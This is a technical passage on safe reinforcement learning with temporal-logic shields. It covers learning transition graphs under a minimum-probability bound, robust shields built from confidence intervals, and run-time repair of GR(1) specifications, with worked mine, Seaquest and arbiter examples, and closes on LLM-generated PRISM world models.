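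### Learning which transitions exist

One fall proves that there is a stairwell, but no number of safe checks proves that there isn't one. A learner that doesn't know the support therefore needs some other assumption, usually a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every transition that exists. (Křetínský and colleagues gave their learner both the support and such a bound.)

Suppose the bound is 0.05. If the stairwell exists, the chance that $n$ checks all miss it is at most $0.95^n$. To rule it out with 99% confidence, the robot needs

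$$0.95^n \le 0.01, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.95} \approx 89.8,$$

which means 90 checks. The conclusion is only as good as the bound. If the real chance of a fall is 0.001, 90 checks miss the stairwell 91% of the time.

A learner has to rule out many transitions at once. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 candidate transitions, and the learner must try each action 207 times in each state to be 99% confident about all of them together. The number of tries grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate transitions.

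Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, give an algorithm for learning the whole transition graph this way. Their learner always starts an episode in the same state, so it first has to find its way to the others:

1. For each state, learn a policy that reaches it with positive probability.
2. Follow that policy to the state and try an action there. Repeat until each action has had enough tries.
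3. Add a transition to the graph if it has occurred at least once.

The formula for how many tries are enough is more conservative than the direct count. For the model with 10 states and 4 actions, it gives about 7,700 tries of each action in each state. The algorithm also stops an episode that may be stuck, but only after a time limit that grows exponentially with the number of states. For 10 states and a bound of 0.05, the limit is about $6 \times 10^{14}$ steps.

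Majumdar and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, without some such bound, no algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy for every LTL formula from a number of tries fixed in advance. For example, the stairwell lowers the best achievable probability from one to zero, however rarely the robot falls in. For any fixed number of tries, the chance of falling in can be so small that the robot probably never does so during them.

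Even with a correct bound, the guarantee is no longer certain. The engineer has 99% confidence that the graph is right. If it is, the specification holds with probability one, but if it is wrong, the specification may fail in every run.

The robot is also unprotected during the tries, so if the stairwell exists, the robot discovers it by falling in. Majumdar and colleagues can restart the system after such an episode, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible in a building. The initial controller's record is a safer source of data. If that controller has already made thousands of checks, the engineer can use them to rule out unseen outcomes of "check" at no further risk. However, the record has no data on actions that the initial controller never takes, and those actions may earn more.

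Once the learner has the graph, their main algorithm learns to satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability. "Regret-free" means that the average shortfall from that probability tends to zero over the episodes. The total shortfall can still grow, roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the algorithm doesn't meet the requirement that every controller used during learning be correct.

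### Shields for a range of possible probabilities

When the specification must hold with a stated probability, errors in the estimated transition probabilities matter, not only errors in their support. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields for *robust MDPs*, in which each action has a set of possible probability distributions instead of one. The specification is a safety formula that must hold with at least the required probability, whichever distribution an imaginary adversary picks from the set at each step.

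The sets come from data. A standard statistical method uses how often an outcome occurs over repeated tries of an action to compute an interval that contains the outcome's true probability with a chosen confidence. In the icy cell next to the hole, the robot slides into the hole 1% of the time. If the limit on the risk per trip is 1.5%, the robot could cross the ice on every trip and stay within the limit, but the shield has to assume that the probability of sliding is at the upper end of the interval. The last column shows how often the shield can let the robot cross if the robot takes the long way round on the other trips.

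| Tries | Slides | 95% interval for the chance of a slide | Share of trips across the ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 100% |

As in *SC2*, the learner divides its remaining risk among the possible next states, but here the division must stay within the budget even under the worst distribution in the set.

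Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is *sound and optimal*. It is sound because every policy it allows meets the required probability whatever the adversary chooses. It is optimal because, for every policy that is safe in this worst case, the shield allows one that earns at least as much, or almost as much if the algorithm computes the risks only approximately. The shield can still lose reward by excluding policies that are safe in the real environment but not in the worst case. After 100 tries, for example, the robot is not allowed to cross on every trip, although doing so is safe on the real ice. As the number of tries grows, the sets shrink and this loss disappears.

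If the true probabilities lie in the sets, the shielded policy is also safe in the real system. The engineer has to either know the support or supply $p_{\min}$. With $p_{\min}$, the method treats the list of observed outcomes as complete once the lower ends of their intervals add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$. For "check" at the bench, with two equally likely outcomes and $p_{\min} = 0.05$, this takes about 2,700 tries with 99% intervals, compared with 90 by the direct count.

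The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With too few samples, the worst case exceeded the limit whatever the learner did, so no shield existed. With more samples, the learner's return rose towards what it earned with a shield built from the true probabilities, and the robust shields met the required probability. Learners using shields built from single best estimates often earned more reward, but frequently fell short of the required probability when samples were scarce. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes and three training runs, so the proof is stronger support for the robust shields than these figures are.

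The samples came from a simulator, so the shield did not make collecting them any safer. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead gathers data with a shield already in place and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. While the estimates are uncertain, the shield can be too strict or too permissive. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, so the learner may never gather the data that would show it to be acceptable. An optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows the action, though its true risk may exceed the limit.

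### When an assumption fails at run time

An engineer can also write down what the environment may do, without any probabilities. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, do this for a robot that has to reach a moving charger within every 90 time steps, even during training. They assume a limit on the charger's speed and on disturbances such as wind. Their shield leaves the learner alone as long as

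$$\text{time left} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{distance} + \text{charger's top speed} \times \text{time left}}{\text{robot's top speed} - \text{largest disturbance}} .$$

Suppose that in the model the robot can move 2 metres per step, wind can reduce that by up to 0.5, and the charger can move at most 0.5. At a distance of 30 metres, the robot must set off with at least 30 steps left. If the real charger can retreat at 1 metre per step, the journey may take 60 steps and the robot may arrive late.

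In simulations that respected the assumed limits, the robot satisfied this rule 99.56% of the time during training, and met a harder set of deadlines 95.2% of the time. In most failures, the robot arrived slightly late. The method lets the robot miss a deadline when it cannot move fast enough.

*GR(1)*, a widely used fragment of LTL, makes such assumptions part of the specification:

$$\text{assumptions about the environment} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{guarantees by the system}.$$

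Synthesis for these formulas takes polynomial time. But an implication is true whenever its first part is false, so once the environment breaks an assumption, any behaviour satisfies the specification. The original proof is still valid, but it no longer guarantees anything about how the controller behaves.

#### Repairing the specification

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, check the assumptions while the system runs and change the specification when one fails. Their main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water is high, and it must stay off after methane appears, because it could cause an explosion. The two rules conflict if both happen at once, so the engineer assumes that they never do. When the checker sees high water and methane together, the repair proceeds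 as follows:

1. Weaken the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. Here the algorithm drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
2. Test whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees. Here none can.
3. If not, find a way for the environment to force a violation, and weaken the guarantees to remove it. Repeat until a controller exists. The rule for high water becomes "pump if the water is high and there is no methane".
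4. Compute a new shield.

A program that learns logical rules from examples proposes the changes, and a synthesis tool tests them. The logic doesn't determine which rule to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the water rule because they consider running the pump when methane is present the greater danger.

The checker cannot do this for liveness assumptions. In an extended version of the example, the system must also clear high water again and again. No controller can meet this requirement if methane stays forever, so the engineer has to assume that methane-free periods of at least two steps keep recurring. The checker can only warn that there has been no such period for a long time. The shield keeps the liveness guarantees achievable but doesn't force the learner to achieve them.

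#### The mine and the submarine

In the mine experiment, Georgescu and colleagues trained learners in a simulation where the assumption held and tested them in one where it could fail. Rewards were negative because they penalized pumping, switching and high water.

| Controller | Average reward in the test | Met the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| fixed, from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
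| fixed, from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| learner with a fixed shield for both original rules | −747 | 0% |
| learner with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The learner with the adaptive shield incurred about 25% less cost than the fixed controller that obeyed the same repaired rules.

The other test used the submarine game Seaquest. The original specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it used two per step once the supply had fallen to 48. The repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped two diver-rescue goals that were no longer achievable. With the adaptive shield, the learner never ran out of oxygen and scored 59 on average, whereas with a fixed shield from the original specification it ran out in every test and scored 0. With a shield built in advance for the faster rate, it scored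 76, but the results varied too much to show a clear difference from 59. The success rate counted only the oxygen rule, so it doesn't show whether the submarine kept rescuing divers.

Georgescu and colleagues also state that the system's current state always lies in the repaired winning region. This doesn't follow from their theorem, because the original shield may already have let the system reach a state from which it can't be saved. Suppose the submarine is at its greatest depth, 92, with 24 units of oxygen. It rises 4 per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface. That is enough oxygen if it uses one unit per step, but if use rises to two, it needs 46 units, and no repair that keeps the oxygen rule can save it. In the experiment, oxygen use rose when the submarine had 48 units left, just enough to surface from any depth.

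### Whether a repaired specification is still the original guarantee

A repaired specification is a new guarantee, and an engineer has to compare it with the old one. Let $A$ and $G$ be the original assumptions and guarantees, and $G'$ the repaired guarantees. The repair takes away nothing that the original proof promised if

$$A \wedge G' \;\Rightarrow\; G,$$

that is, if the repaired guarantees imply the original ones whenever the environment respects the original assumptions.

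The mine example passes this test because, if high water and methane never coincide, "pump if the water is high and there is no methane" requires the same as "pump if the water is high". The submarine example fails it because, if the oxygen had kept falling at the normal rate, the original specification would still have required the two rescue goals that the repair dropped.

A repair can pass the test and still be poor. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives the example of an arbiter that controls two devices' access to a shared connection. The arbiter must eventually grant each request, never grant access to both devices at once, and grant nothing while it is inactive. The original assumption is that it is always active. After a deactivation, an earlier repair method dropped both this assumption and the rule against grants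 while inactive. The repair passes the test because the rule had no effect as long as the arbiter was always active, but the rule does have an effect once the arbiter can be inactive.

A better repair weakens "always active" to "active again and again". The arbiter can then wait until it is active before granting a request, so all the guarantees still hold. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel search a larger set of possible repairs and rank them instead of accepting the first that works. In their five case studies, they found repairs that kept every original guarantee.

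The better repair also has a drawback, because it replaces an assumption that the checker can monitor with a liveness assumption that it cannot. If the arbiter stays off forever, the requests go unanswered and the checker raises no alarm.

The correctness theorem for the mine and the submarine requires that the new assumptions fit the observed run, that a controller exist, and that the new rules be no stricter than the old ones. These conditions don't determine which repair to choose, since replacing every rule with "true" would meet them all. The algorithm avoids this by trying smaller changes first, but an engineer who needs a guarantee to hold unconditionally has to mark it as one that no repair may weaken.

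### Where the model of a larger agent could come from

All these methods need at least a list of states and actions, and most also need a transition graph. Software can supply both for small simulated worlds, such as the grids of Pranger and Könighofer, because a program already defines every move, but no such program exists for a warehouse full of people and forklifts.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse. A *foundation world model* would be a reusable model of many environments that also records how reliable each of its parts is. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot has learned mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and discovers a shortcut that appears to offer more reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has not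 seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should therefore mark the shortcut as uncertified.

When the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a large language model would write a small program in PRISM, the modelling language that shielding tools already use. A verifier would check the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise the program. The robot would then act on the result, collect new data and repeat the process.

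Delgrange proposes the complete system but reports no experiments with it. Earlier work supports some of its parts. Researchers have learned compact models with a measured error and proved safe-policy-improvement theorems for deep reinforcement learning, but that work did not include a practical algorithm that uses the learned model to choose actions. Delgrange expects that generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be too slow, and that errors in the model or the specification may build up.

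The verifier also checks the program against the specification, not against the warehouse. If the language model leaves out the forklifts, the verifier can correctly prove that the shortcut in the program is collision-free. Someone has to observe the real shortcut to discover the omission, and if nobody has, the robot may have to go there without a guarantee.
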